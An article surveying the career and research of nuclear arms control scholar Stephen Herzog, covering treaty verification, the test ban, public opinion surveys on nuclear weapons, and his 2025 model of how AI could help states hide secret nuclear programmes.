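# The career and work of Stephen Herzog, nuclear arms control scholar

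## Education, government service and first research on verification

Stephen Herzog is an American political scientist who studies nuclear arms control, the restraints that states accept, by agreement or on their own, on developing, holding or using nuclear weapons. He directs the Vermont office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) at Middlebury College, where he is also Professor of the Practice, and edits the centre's journal, *The Nonproliferation Review*. He now also writes about AI and weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical weapons), but he began with verification, the older and more technical problem of how to tell whether a state is keeping a nuclear promise.

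Herzog took a BA in international relations at Knox College and an MA in security studies at Georgetown University, according to his biography at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Before his doctorate he worked at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group in Washington, and at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear arsenal and runs programmes to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center describes his NNSA job as program manager for treaty verification. Herzog writes in *A Way Forward With North Korea* (2018) that he led technical delegations in places ranging from the Caucasus to Southeast Asia, which worked with foreign specialists on detecting nuclear explosions and preparing for inspections.

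By January 2017 he was a doctoral student in political science at Yale. He was a Stanton Nuclear Security predoctoral fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs in 2019–20 and a predoctoral research fellow there in 2020–21. He received his PhD from Yale with distinction and then moved to ETH Zurich.

### What inspectors watch

Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. The central treaty in the field is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States that join it without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they open their civilian nuclear plants to inspections and monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), known as safeguards. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), by Herzog and the Yale political scientist David Allison, describes how inspectors periodically visit declared sites,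 install seals and cameras, and review the operators' records. Governments with reconnaissance satellites and signals intelligence often share what they collect.

Nearly all of this effort goes into fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. Civilian nuclear power uses some of the same facilities. The equipment that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it much further for a weapon, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Fuel Cycle* explains, and plutonium forms in the fuel as a reactor burns it. Enrichment, and the reprocessing that separates plutonium from spent fuel, are easier to detect than weapons assembly because they require large facilities or give off emissions that sensors can pick up. Assembly gives off no such emissions and can take place in one or several small laboratories, so inspectors focus on the earlier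 stage.

This works only where inspectors know to look. In 1991 it came out that Iraq had run an extensive secret nuclear programme, including undeclared sites, that safeguards had largely missed. The IAEA later gained wider inspection rights under the Additional Protocol, but only in states that consent to it.

A state can also pass every inspection and break no rules, yet be a good part of the way to a bomb because it owns an enrichment plant and employs people who know how to run it. This is called nuclear latency. Some states seek it on purpose, a strategy that the political scientist Vipin Narang calls "hedging", as distinct from "hiding" (building the bomb in secret) or "sprinting" (racing for it in the open). Allison and Herzog add that states move between these strategies as their chances of escaping detection change.

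### The test ban

Herzog's government work supported a different treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. Forty-four named states must ratify it before it enters into force, and when Herzog published *The Nuclear Test Ban* (2017), eight had not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States, whose Senate voted it down in 1999. Yet most of the treaty's monitoring system was already running, with 285 of 337 planned stations and laboratories certified. Some stations detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, which help to show where an event took place and whether it was natural. Others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. The data go to a centre in Vienna run by the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, and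 from there to member governments.

Herzog wanted the incoming Trump administration to seek ratification, but most of the article covers steps it could take without the Senate. It could press allies such as Egypt, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to let their stations come online. It could sign an agreement with the CTBTO on running the stations on US territory, since the United States hosts more of them than any other country. It could also help friendly states build extra national stations, which the treaty permits but no country had yet set up.

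One of his reasons was that governments, rather than international scientists, will decide whether a country may have cheated. Once the treaty is in force, an on-site inspection will need 30 votes from an Executive Council of 51 states. A government with no analysts of its own would have to trust other people's analysis when it voted. Only 129 of the 183 signatories had a national data centre at the time, and Herzog wanted the United States to help the rest. For countries that cared little about nuclear tests, he suggested starting with other uses of the data, such as tsunami warnings and earthquake maps.

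The technical case was strong. A 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences had concluded that even very advanced states would find it extremely difficult to test in secret, and the network had detected every North Korean test. Herzog hoped that better monitoring would weaken the critics' objections and create pressure for ratification that began with scientists and spread upward. But by his own account, fights over the Iran deal and an arms treaty with Russia may explain why the Obama administration made only modest efforts, and better seismology would not resolve those fights. The treaty was still not in force at the end of 2025. Kimball (2025), the head of the Arms Control Association, notes that Trump suggested in October that he would order American testing to resume.

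In 2018 Herzog proposed asking North Korea to sign and then ratify the CTBT. In April its leader, Kim Jong Un, had announced a halt to nuclear tests and the closure of the Punggye-ri test site, and in June he met Trump in Singapore. Herzog did not expect Kim to give up his weapons soon, and joining the treaty was a smaller request. He made the case in War on the Rocks the day before the summit and at more length afterwards in *After the Summit* (2018).

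The argument is that outsiders could verify a ban on nuclear tests more easily than they could inspect North Korea's whole weapons programme. At least 141 known sites had some connection with the programme, and opening them all to inspectors would have been a huge concession from a secretive government, but testing happened in one place. A ban would also have limited the programme, because North Korea had carried out six tests, against 1,030 by the United States, and without more it would struggle to make its warheads smaller or much more powerful. Inspection was needed because, when the regime blew up tunnels at Punggye-ri in May 2018, it had withdrawn its invitation to foreign experts and let journalists watch instead. Satellite pictures afterwards showed the entrances razed, but the tunnels behind them may have survived. The CTBTO had inspectors who had rehearsed such work in large field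 exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan, but its formal right to inspect begins only when the treaty enters into force, so Kim would have had to invite them.

Herzog thought a second, secret test site was unlikely, partly because analysts could by then use machine learning to help them search satellite images, though he would not rule it out. This is an early mention in his work of AI as an aid to detection.

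Critics could reply that Kim would be giving up something he had already said he did not need. Herzog answered that countries face harsher consequences for breaking a treaty than for never joining it. North Korea had ratified the NPT, left it in 2003 and tested in 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. When India and Pakistan, which had never joined, tested in 1998, the Council only condemned them. The argument relies heavily on these few cases, and the countries differed in much besides their treaty record, including how much diplomatic support they had. The summits ended without a North Korean signature.

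### Why states sign, and why they ratify

The test ban also led Herzog to his dissertation question, which was why states often sign a nuclear treaty and then wait years to ratify it, or never do. He gave a tentative answer in *After the Negotiations: Understanding Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control* (2019), a memo for a seminar of Stanton fellows that carries the dissertation's working title. His question concerned "potential proliferators", states that might have sought nuclear weapons, and he had studied Brazil, Egypt, Japan and Romania, each in relation to both the NPT and the CTBT. He worked in archives abroad and interviewed dozens of diplomats, scientists and officials, many of whom he could reach because he had been an official himself. In one country he interviewed the former head of state who had decided to join.

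Earlier researchers had mostly studied either signing or ratification, or treated the two as a single act. Herzog separates them. For the test ban, he describes signing as saying "no" to nuclear tests and ratifying as saying "never". In his theory, a state signs to declare what kind of state it is. A government that still thinks military nuclear technology would bring it status or security will not sign until its ambitions change, unless a powerful patron pressures it and it is too weak to resist. Ratifying is a serious commitment, because the state gives up something that might one day help it survive, and because inspections and foreign intelligence make cheating dangerous. Even a state that is only suspected of cheating can suffer badly, as Iraq did in 2003. A state therefore ratifies, he argues, only when its region is stable and it has protection against serious threats. A state that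 joins after the treaty is in force has to take both steps at once.

Egypt shows the appeal of distinguishing between signing a treaty and ratifying it. It signed the CTBT but, as Herzog noted in 2017, had not ratified it. Herzog criticizes three rival accounts for treating the two steps as one, which makes such cases hard to explain. Way and Sasikumar found statistically that states under threat tend not to sign the NPT, while states that need energy tend to sign it. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated each state's likelihood of ratifying from its underlying preference for treaties. Coe and Vaynman built a formal model in which states join either willingly or under pressure from the superpowers.

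Egypt cannot count as a test of the theory, though, because it was one of the four cases Herzog used to build it. He names a different weakness, which is that some small states meet all his conditions and still do not join. Diplomats from places like Tonga had told him that nuclear treaties were not a priority for a tiny bureaucracy, and he leaves such states out of the theory's scope. Arguably, a bigger problem is that all four of his countries eventually renounced the bomb. Their positions shifted over the decades, which gives him some variation to work with, but India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, are the harder cases for explaining what keeps a state out.

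He returned to the question in a book chapter, *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (2025), which sorts the existing explanations into five camps: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that come with the treaty, and domestic politics. His dissertation drew mainly on security and pressure, and to a lesser extent on status. The chapter is more cautious than the memo, in which he had promised a first general theory covering several treaties. Herzog now stresses that several causes work together and that researchers have yet to decide between the camps. He plans to follow the chapter with a book on multilateral nuclear arms control. According to BASIC, a British think tank on nuclear policy, he was already drafting it in Zurich, and the Belfer Center still describes it as a manuscript in progress.

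### The "danger zone"

In *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation 'Danger Zone'* (2020), Herzog turned from states' treaty commitments to their technical capabilities, and to the old worry over which country will get the bomb next. The fuel cycle is the chain of steps that turns uranium into reactor fuel and deals with the fuel after use. Observers often suspect any state that is mastering it of seeking a weapon. Herzog proposed that this suspicion should rise and then fall as a state's capabilities grow. Below a certain threshold, a state probably cannot build a bomb. Above it lies a danger zone. A state that passes through this zone and develops a mature civilian industry without building a weapon is unlikely to build one later.

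This means that more latency does not always bring more risk. Herzog supported the proposition with a preliminary analysis using a Nuclear Fuel Cycle Index, a rough tool for comparing how far states have advanced, intended to complement political judgement. He drew lessons for Iran, Saudi Arabia, Japan and South Korea. If the proposition holds, Japan, which has had an advanced civilian programme for decades, should cause less alarm than a newcomer with the same ambitions. He recommended that policymakers pay more attention to historical cases and that scholars pay more attention to the fuel cycle itself.

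It is less clear whether the zone explains anything. States that passed through it without building a bomb may never have much wanted one, or may have had an ally to protect them. In that case, their restraint would last only as long as their lack of interest or the alliance. Herzog made a similar point in a memo the year before, warning that even countries with firmly embedded positions can change course if their national ambitions evolve. The lower threshold is also open to doubt, because it stays where it is only while the technology is hard to master. In later work on AI, Herzog and Allison considered what happens when the technology becomes easier to master.

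### An exchange on secret capabilities

Allison and Herzog first wrote together in 2020, in response to *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in *International Security* by Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long. The article was about clandestine capabilities, which the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* defines as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. A state can't deter a rival with a weapon the rival doesn't know about, but a rival that learns of the weapon can start developing a countermeasure. Green and Long argued that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal such a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the adversary may not be able to counter it.

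Their evidence came from the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, found the argument persuasive but thought the choice less stark than the title suggests, because a state can reveal a capability while keeping the technical details secret.

Allison and Herzog's reply appeared in the fall 2020 issue with a response from Green and Long, five pages in all, as *Correspondence* (2020). Its subtitle, *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, puts the spread of technology at the centre of the dispute. In Green and Long's trade-off, the state with the secret worries about a rival's countermeasures, whereas technology that spreads can also reach states that had no part in the original competition. In their 2025 paper, Allison and Herzog cite the exchange and Herzog's work on the danger zone to support the point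 that the last steps towards a bomb can take place in small or scattered facilities, where inspectors have little chance of seeing them.

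## ETH Zurich and the move to Middlebury

Herzog's Harvard fellowship ended in 2021, and that year or soon afterwards he joined the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology. He was a lecturer and senior researcher in nuclear arms control there until mid-2024. The centre teaches, does research and advises clients on Swiss and international security, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zürich*. Herzog wrote with his colleagues Alexander Bollfrass, who studied how well intelligence agencies assess other countries' nuclear programmes, and Dominika Kunertova, who worked on drones and other new military technologies.

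From 2022 to 2025 Herzog was also academic co-chair of the Beyond Nuclear Deterrence Working Group, part of a research network that the MacArthur Foundation ran with Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. On Middlebury's New Frontiers podcast (*Nuclear Threats*, 2026), Herzog calls nuclear deterrence a game of hostage-taking, in which every major American city is about half an hour from destruction, as are Russian and Chinese cities.

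Herzog supports disarmament, but he thinks its advocates should study deterrence and argue respectfully with people who believe in it. According to the Ikeda Center's *Stephen Herzog*, he told a conference of teachers that students at a Swedish university had walked out when he lectured on deterrence. He answered that the best case against nuclear weapons lies in the plans deterrence advocates have made for using them. He also compared the long record of near misses to driving home after three drinks, since arriving safely doesn't show that it was safe to drive.

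### How firm is support for a nuclear ban?

Much of Herzog's research in these years was about what ordinary people think of nuclear weapons. The first experiments predate his time in Zurich and concern the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. The treaty bans possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the Nobel Peace Prize for its part in creating the treaty, hopes that public opinion will eventually push reluctant governments to sign. That strategy depends on the public continuing to support the treaty after governments start arguing against it.

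*Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) tested this in Japan. The Japanese government relies on the American "nuclear umbrella", the promise that the United States will defend its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, and opposes the TPNW. In August 2019 the researchers surveyed 1,333 people, with quotas for age, gender and prefecture. Everyone read a short description of the treaty. One group of 260 then said straight away whether Japan should join; 75% said yes, 17.7% said no and the rest were undecided.

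The other four groups each read an argument against the treaty before answering. Three of the arguments came from the Japanese government: that the treaty could weaken the American umbrella, that it had no effective way to verify disarmament, and that it might damage the norms of the NPT. The fourth used social pressure, with respondents reading that 74% of people who had answered like them opposed the treaty. The researchers had invented this figure and later disclosed that they had done so. Support stayed between 72% and 75% in every group.

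Americans were easier to persuade. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) ran a parallel experiment with 1,219 people in the United States, reported in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*. About 65% of those who read no counterargument backed the treaty, but every message lowered support. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reran the analysis in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, found no coding errors that undermined it, and added a breakdown by gender. The table gives their figures for the change in support, in percentage points.

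| Message against the treaty | All respondents | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people like you oppose it | −10.4 | −17.6 | −4.2 |
| It would weaken US security | −17.0 | −27.6 | −7.5 |
| It would undermine NPT norms | −8.4 | −20.0 | +2.9 |
| It has weak verification and enforcement | −19.1 | −21.9 | −17.1 |

The security and verification arguments each reduced support from a clear majority to slightly less than half. The effect of the norms argument is less certain, because its standard error is 4.4 points, about half the size of the effect. Daarstad and colleagues also emphasize that men who read the norms argument became more favourable to the treaty, but with roughly 120 men in each group, a rise of 2.9 points could easily be chance. The difference between women and men on the security argument is more interesting. Women started out more supportive, at 72.3% against 57.9%, so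 their support could drop further.

The obvious reason the same kinds of argument failed in Japan is the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Every August the Japanese hear survivors, known as hibakusha, argue for disarmament, and many have probably already heard the government's objections. Most Americans seldom hear either side. This would also explain why the messages in the American experiment changed people's views of the treaty but had little effect on their existing opposition to nuclear weapons.

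The American respondents read a criticism with no reply to it, unlike in a real political debate. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that when Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, who study American attitudes to nuclear use, exposed people to competing messages, counterarguments largely cancelled most effects. One lasting effect came from the message that using nuclear weapons might set a precedent for others to use them against the United States or its allies. So the drops of 17 and 19 points probably overstate what a government could achieve against organized opponents.

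Firm public support hasn't been enough to change policy in Japan either. Baron and colleagues had concluded that the Japanese government could not hide from the treaty, and suggested that it might at least send a delegation to the first meeting of its members. Japan did not send observers to the third meeting, in March 2025, and APLN's *Hibakusha's Call* describes strong criticism from survivors and the wider public. A survey can show that most voters would support signing, but not that they would punish the government for refusing, which depends on how much they care about the treaty compared with other issues. Herzog told the teachers' conference that nuclear weapons come near the bottom when pollsters ask people for their ten most important concerns.

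### Wanting the bomb and wanting to ban it

By the early 2020s, findings on public opinion about nuclear weapons seemed contradictory. Sagan and Valentino had found that nearly 60% of Americans would back a nuclear strike on Iran that killed two million civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Yet about two-thirds of Americans also wanted to join a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. In *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog examined whether the same people held both views. In June 2023 they surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries on six continents, including several where researchers had rarely or never asked the public about nuclear weapons.

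They gave each person two scores from zero to three. The deterrence score gave a point each for approving of American nuclear retaliation for a conventional attack on an ally, approving of it for a nuclear attack, and wanting one's own country to build nuclear weapons or add to those it had. The disarmament score gave a point each for strongly rejecting the idea that nuclear use can be moral, wanting a smaller American arsenal, and supporting the TPNW. A majority in every country had at least one point on both scores, which the researchers call holding competing views.

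Support for the TPNW ranged from 68% to 85% across the countries, according to VCDNP's *Global Public Views on Nuclear Deterrence and Nuclear Disarmament* (2025), an account of a seminar Herzog gave in Vienna. Support was almost the same in countries under the US nuclear umbrella (about 75%) as in non-nuclear countries outside it (77%). But in a third of the countries, a clear majority also wanted their government to acquire nuclear weapons or build more: 85% in Egypt, 79% in Saudi Arabia, 75% in India, 69% in South Korea and 66% in Turkey, with smaller majorities in Indonesia, Taiwan and Nigeria. Indonesia and Nigeria have ratified the TPNW. Across the whole sample, 65% thought nuclear use could not be morally justified, and 53% would approve of the United States using nuclear weapons against a country that had attacked its ally with conventional weapons.

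"It's not either/or, it's if/then for global publics," Herzog said in Vienna. In his view, people want to be safe and treat disarmament and deterrence as two ways of getting there, switching to the other when the one they prefer looks out of reach. This is plausible but goes further than the data. The published article offers several explanations, such as people wanting disarmament for others and deterrence for themselves, and does not choose between them.

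The survey's questions may also account for some of the contradiction. The survey described the TPNW as a treaty that "seeks to ban all nuclear weapons worldwide". Someone can consistently want every country to give up nuclear weapons and want their own country to keep them until that happens. Only 31% favoured the United States cutting its arsenal alone, which fits this interpretation well. The threshold for competing views is also low, since it includes anyone who supports a worldwide ban and would retaliate after a nuclear attack. However, the researchers report that the most common result was a moderate level of conflict, above that minimum, and that the pattern held among veterans, people with graduate degrees and people who work in policy.

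The effect of wording and setting is clearest in Japan. In a 2018 study by Allison, Herzog and Jiyoung Ko, which took respondents through a simulated crisis, 85% of the Japanese public would not support American nuclear use against North Korea even after a North Korean nuclear strike on Japan. In the 2023 survey, majorities in every country, including Japan, approved of American nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack on an ally. Russia's war in Ukraine may have changed some minds in between, but it seems more likely that people answer a one-line question about an unnamed ally differently than they do when they have to imagine a nearby crisis.

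### Do policymakers listen?

*Atomic Responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025), which Herzog co-wrote, tests whether public opinion on nuclear weapons influences the people who advise or scrutinize leaders. Sceptics have long doubted that public views matter, since a handful of leaders would make the decision. The researchers recruited members of the British Parliament, along with British and American government employees in policy jobs, and gave them realistic crisis scenarios with different levels of public support for a nuclear strike. They then asked for the participants' own views.

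High public support made participants noticeably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against an adversary that had none. It also made them think their national leader was more likely to order a strike. The effect was weaker when the adversary had already used nuclear weapons, perhaps because other considerations matter more in that case. Participants also found a foreign government's nuclear threat more believable when that country's public supported it.

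This is better evidence than a public poll that public opinion can influence policy, though it still concerns what people say about an imaginary crisis. The experiment also presented the level of public support as known. In a real crisis, officials would be reading polls, and the 24-country survey suggests that responses could lean either way depending on the question. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the public differs from national security elites partly because it knows and thinks little about the subject. If so, a president who wanted public backing for a strike, or for a disarmament treaty, might be able to create some of it. Sukin and colleagues conclude much the same about political leaders who want to build a coalition for either policy.

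Florian Eblenkamp, ICAN's advocacy coordinator, also responded to the study, and Herzog wrote a rejoinder. The Peace Research Center Prague, where some of Herzog's co-authors work, published both in its *Series of policy briefs in response to scholarly article "Atomic Responsiveness"*.

### The NPT and the war in Ukraine

Public demand for nuclear weapons matters less while the NPT holds. In *Durable Institution Under Fire? The NPT Confronts Emerging Multipolarity* (2022), Gibbons and Herzog examined whether the treaty will continue to hold as power spreads to more states. It has lasted for half a century, but for much of that time the United States was either one of two superpowers or the only one.

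Herzog gave the example of civilian nuclear exports in the podcast. A country that buys the technology from the United States has to accept certain nonproliferation conditions. But Russia, now the world's largest exporter, does not require its customers, including Egypt and Belarus, to accept the Additional Protocol and its wider inspections. He expects China to start exporting on a large scale within a few years, on terms nobody yet knows. Each sale could be legal under the NPT and still leave inspectors with less access to a growing industry.

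There is a good case that the system has worked so far. John F. Kennedy warned in the 1960s that there might soon be 15, 25 or more nuclear-armed states, and today there are nine. It is harder to say how much of that is due to the treaty, and Herzog gives a good deal of credit to American alliances. Presidents promised to defend allies, stationed nuclear weapons on some allies' territory, and kept troops abroad whose deaths in an attack would press Washington to respond. He thinks the second Trump administration has put all of this in doubt. If the guarantees failed, he thinks South Korea would be the most likely country to build a bomb, though he still considers that unlikely.

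Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made these worries more urgent. Herzog wrote about the invasion with Bollfrass in *The War in Ukraine and Global Nuclear Order* (2022) and returned to it in several later articles. In the podcast, he said Vladimir Putin has used nuclear threats to keep NATO out while Russia fights a conventional war. He doesn't think this changed how deterrence works, because threats were always part of it and Putin was saying publicly what officials and experts had mostly discussed among themselves since the Cold War.

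Other governments may now take a different lesson from it. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia later invaded. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi also gave up their nuclear programmes, and foreign powers later helped overthrow both. A worried government could conclude that only a bomb guarantees its survival. The three cases are not equally good evidence for that. Iraq and Libya never had a weapon to give up, and Ukraine never had independent control of the warheads on its soil. But governments can still believe the lesson and act on it, even if the analogy is strained.

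The war also tested American reassurance, and Herzog and his co-authors surveyed people in 24 countries about it. "Reliable Not Reckless", their *Foreign Policy* article, which CNS's *Stephen Herzog Articles* lists among his 2025 publications, describes how the public viewed the Biden administration's large but restricted military aid.

### *Atomic Backfires*

*Atomic Backfires: When Nuclear Policies Fail* (2025), which Herzog co-edited for MIT Press, is about how policies meant to reduce nuclear danger, including sanctions, treaties, security guarantees and military strikes, can make it worse. Its argument is that leaders tend to choose policies that look cheap and easy, and think too little about the effects several years later. For example, if sanctions cut a country off from foreign suppliers and it learns to make the parts at home, its nuclear programme becomes harder to monitor.

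The clearest case, as Herzog tells it in the podcast, comes from a chapter by the historian James Cameron on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. American negotiators worked hard to keep MIRVs, systems that let a single missile send several warheads to different targets, out of the agreement because the United States was well ahead in them and wanted to keep its lead. They succeeded in the interim agreement of 1972, which left the Soviet Union equally free to build MIRVs. The Soviets proved very good at building them, and before long Americans feared they were falling behind. The race in MIRVs made the next agreements harder to reach.

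A chapter by Gibbons describes another way arms control can backfire. Barack Obama needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate to approve the New START treaty with Russia, which reduced the number of nuclear weapons. In return, conservative senators demanded tens of billions of dollars to modernize American nuclear forces, so the treaty came with a programme to build better weapons.

Herzog's own chapter returns to the test ban. States fear being bound by a treaty while their rivals are not, so they insist that it take effect only once those rivals have joined. For this reason, the CTBT cannot take effect until all 44 states it names have ratified it. Nine are not currently ratifiers, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In his 2017 article, Herzog mostly looked for ways to work around the holdouts. In the chapter, he partly blames the treaty's design and says that the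 perfect can be the enemy of the good. The TPNW avoided this problem by requiring only 50 ratifications, and it took effect in 2021, but it binds none of the states that have nuclear weapons.

Because the book is about failures, we can't use it to judge how often policies fail. The MIRV case also depends on a guess about what the Soviet Union would have done otherwise, and the Soviet Union might well have built MIRVs under almost any agreement it was willing to sign. Herzog says international policy has done a reasonably good job overall, and he doesn't claim that arms control is usually a mistake. The MIRV case does show the danger of leaving a technology out of an agreement because one side is ahead in it.

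### New technology and private companies

Herzog took up newer technologies with Kunertova, whose listed specialities at ETH included "anticipatory arms control", the attempt to agree on restraint before a technology is turned into a weapon or becomes too widespread to restrict. Herzog and Kunertova (2024) examined how NATO develops and adopts new technology in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*. The alliance has traditionally worked from the top down. Governments identified a threat, such as enemy missiles, then supported production of a system to counter it, usually through established defence contractors.

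That works less well for technologies such as AI and quantum computing. These have both civilian and military uses, and their military value is often unclear at first. ChatGPT, for example, was not commissioned to meet a military requirement. Ghani (2022), in a draft report on NATO's innovation system, had already observed that private companies and independent research institutes had replaced governments as the main drivers of innovation. Herzog and Kunertova concluded that NATO would have to change its own methods to keep up. They also mentioned that quantum computers might one day help to design and make parts for weapons of mass destruction, a link to Herzog's older subject.

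The article is mostly about how NATO can acquire new technology, but the same shift complicates arms control. The NPT and the CTBT bind governments, not the companies that develop powerful AI models. A company may sell the same product to a hospital and an army, and seals or cameras at a declared site would not show which use came first. Any agreement to limit such a technology would need the companies' cooperation, or governments able and willing to compel it.

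### The appointment at CNS

On 26 July 2024, CNS announced that Herzog was joining as Professor of the Practice. The centre is headquartered in Monterey, California, with offices in Washington and Vienna, and Herzog calls it the world's largest non-governmental institute devoted to nuclear nonproliferation. Its founding director, William Potter, praised Herzog's record of "policy-relevant studies".

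Most of the duties CNS (2024) announced continued his work in Zurich. He would work on multilateral nuclear diplomacy and on public opinion about nuclear weapons and civilian nuclear energy, study how to teach nuclear issues, and help edit *The Nonproliferation Review*. He would also work on the spread of emerging technologies, and he brought a paper on AI and nuclear proliferation that he had begun at ETH with Allison.

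## The 2025 model of AI and secret nuclear weapons programmes

In August 2025 Herzog published *Layered Verification*, a report for the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC). Herzog (2025) assumes that the nuclear-armed states have disarmed and asks how to stop anyone from rearming. He argues that watching the former nuclear powers would not be enough, because other states with advanced civilian nuclear programmes would also be close to being able to build a bomb. He proposes overlapping checks, some international and some designed for a particular country, so that a state that gets past one may still be caught by another. He concedes that this would be costly and imperfect, but thinks it could bring the risk down to a level that governments would accept, for less than they now spend on nuclear deterrents.

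Overlapping checks work best when they don't all fail for the same reason. A technology that made a weapons programme smaller, quicker and less dependent on imports could weaken several checks at once. Allison and Herzog examined that possibility in an article they began in Zurich and published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in November 2025. The Society for Risk Analysis gave it a Best Paper award for the year, as Herzog (2025) reported in *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award*.

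### Two kinds of technology

Allison and Herzog describe a race between two kinds of technology. Proliferation-enabling technologies (PETs) make a secret weapons programme easier to run or hide. They include computer simulation, which can replace some physical tests, and automated manufacturing, which can replace some large factories and foreign suppliers. Detection-enhancing technologies (DETs) make such a programme easier to find. They include satellites that detect heat from buildings and software that searches trade records for suspicious purchases.

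AI belongs to both groups, but Allison and Herzog worry more about how it could help the hiders. A weapons programme has always needed people with tacit knowledge, the know-how that specialists gain through experience and can't fully write down. If a language model could supply some of it, a state would need fewer specialists. Companies train general models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for those skills. Some of the same skills are useful in weapons work, so nobody has to build a model specifically for it.

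Detection tools have no comparable market. They are specialized, and their main buyers are governments and inspection agencies, which tend to spend after something has gone wrong. The United States built its CORONA spy satellites in response to Cold War fears, and the exposure of A.Q. Khan's smuggling network led to better tracking of trade and shipping. Even a finished tool may go unused for years while officials validate it or argue about sovereignty and commercial secrets. Allison and Herzog therefore expect detection to improve in steps, while enabling technology improves smoothly.

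### How the model works

The model gives each side a score. P(t) measures how well a state can avoid detection in year t, and D(t) measures how well the rest of the world can detect it. The difference is the Relative Advantage Index (RAI):

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P starts at 20 and D at 50 in the baseline year of 2025, so the index starts at −30. The units are arbitrary, and the scores only reflect the common view that detection is well ahead today.

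P then follows a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. The ceiling is 120, because however good the designs become, a programme still needs material and equipment:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g is higher in the cases where AI improves faster. D stays flat except for upgrades of 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. Allison and Herzog compare these to the arrival of environmental swipe sampling and of routine high-resolution satellite images.

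The index determines the chance that a secret programme is detected:

Pr(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The 0.1 is the minimum chance of detection, since no state can be sure of escaping notice. The curve is steep between this minimum and certainty. The chance of detection is 98% if P is 10 points behind and 12% if P is 10 points ahead.

The last ingredient is how often states try. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 secret attempts a year across the whole world, or one every twenty years. Multiplying that rate by the chance of escaping detection, and adding up over a decade, gives the expected number of undetected attempts:

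R(10) = ∫ 0.05 × [1 − Pr(detection)] dt, from year 0 to year 10

In the mildest case, "Limited AI", language models level off at about the standard of a capable graduate student. Enabling technologies as a whole double every three years at first, so g is 0.23. P reaches D when 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)) equals 55, which happens at 6.27 years. The upgrade in year 7 raises D to 59, but P has reached 60 by then, so P stays above D for the last 3.7 years of the decade.

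The detection curve is so steep that the result can be approximated simply. Almost no attempts escape detection while D is clearly ahead, but nine in ten do once P is clearly ahead. Each year in that second period therefore adds 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 to the expected number of undetected attempts. Over 3.7 years that comes to 0.17, the figure Allison and Herzog report. It corresponds to a 16% chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years if attempts are independent, though they acknowledge that real attempts are not.

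### Faster AI and better detection

The "Disruptive AI" case has a doubling time of 25 months, the interval between OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and its o3 model in April 2025. The "Transformative AI" case has a doubling time of seven months, a common estimate in 2025 for the fastest-improving AI skills. The table shows the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years for each case.

| | Limited AI | Disruptive AI | Transformative AI |
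|---|---|---|---|
| Initial doubling time of P | 36 months | 25 months | 7 months |
| P overtakes D (ordinary upgrades) | year 6.3 | year 4.4 | year 1.1 |
| Ordinary upgrades | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Large early upgrades | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary upgrades, opportunism | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Large early upgrades, opportunism | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

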